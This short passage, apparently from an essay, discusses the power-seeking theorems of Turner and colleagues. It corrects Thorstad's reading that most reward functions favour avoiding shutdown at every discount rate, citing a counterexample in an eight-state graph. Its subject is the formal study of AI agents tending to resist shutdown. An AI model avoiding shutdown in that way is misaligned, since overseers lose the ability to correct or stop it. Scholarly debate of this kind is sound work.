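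Critics can overstate the theorems too. Thorstad says that in the eight-state graph, most reward functions favour going right over shutting down at *every* discount rate. The orbit in which shutdown beat the right-hand branch by 7 to 6 is a counterexample. Turner and colleagues make their shutdown claim only for long-run average reward. None of Thorstad's objections depends on this mistake.
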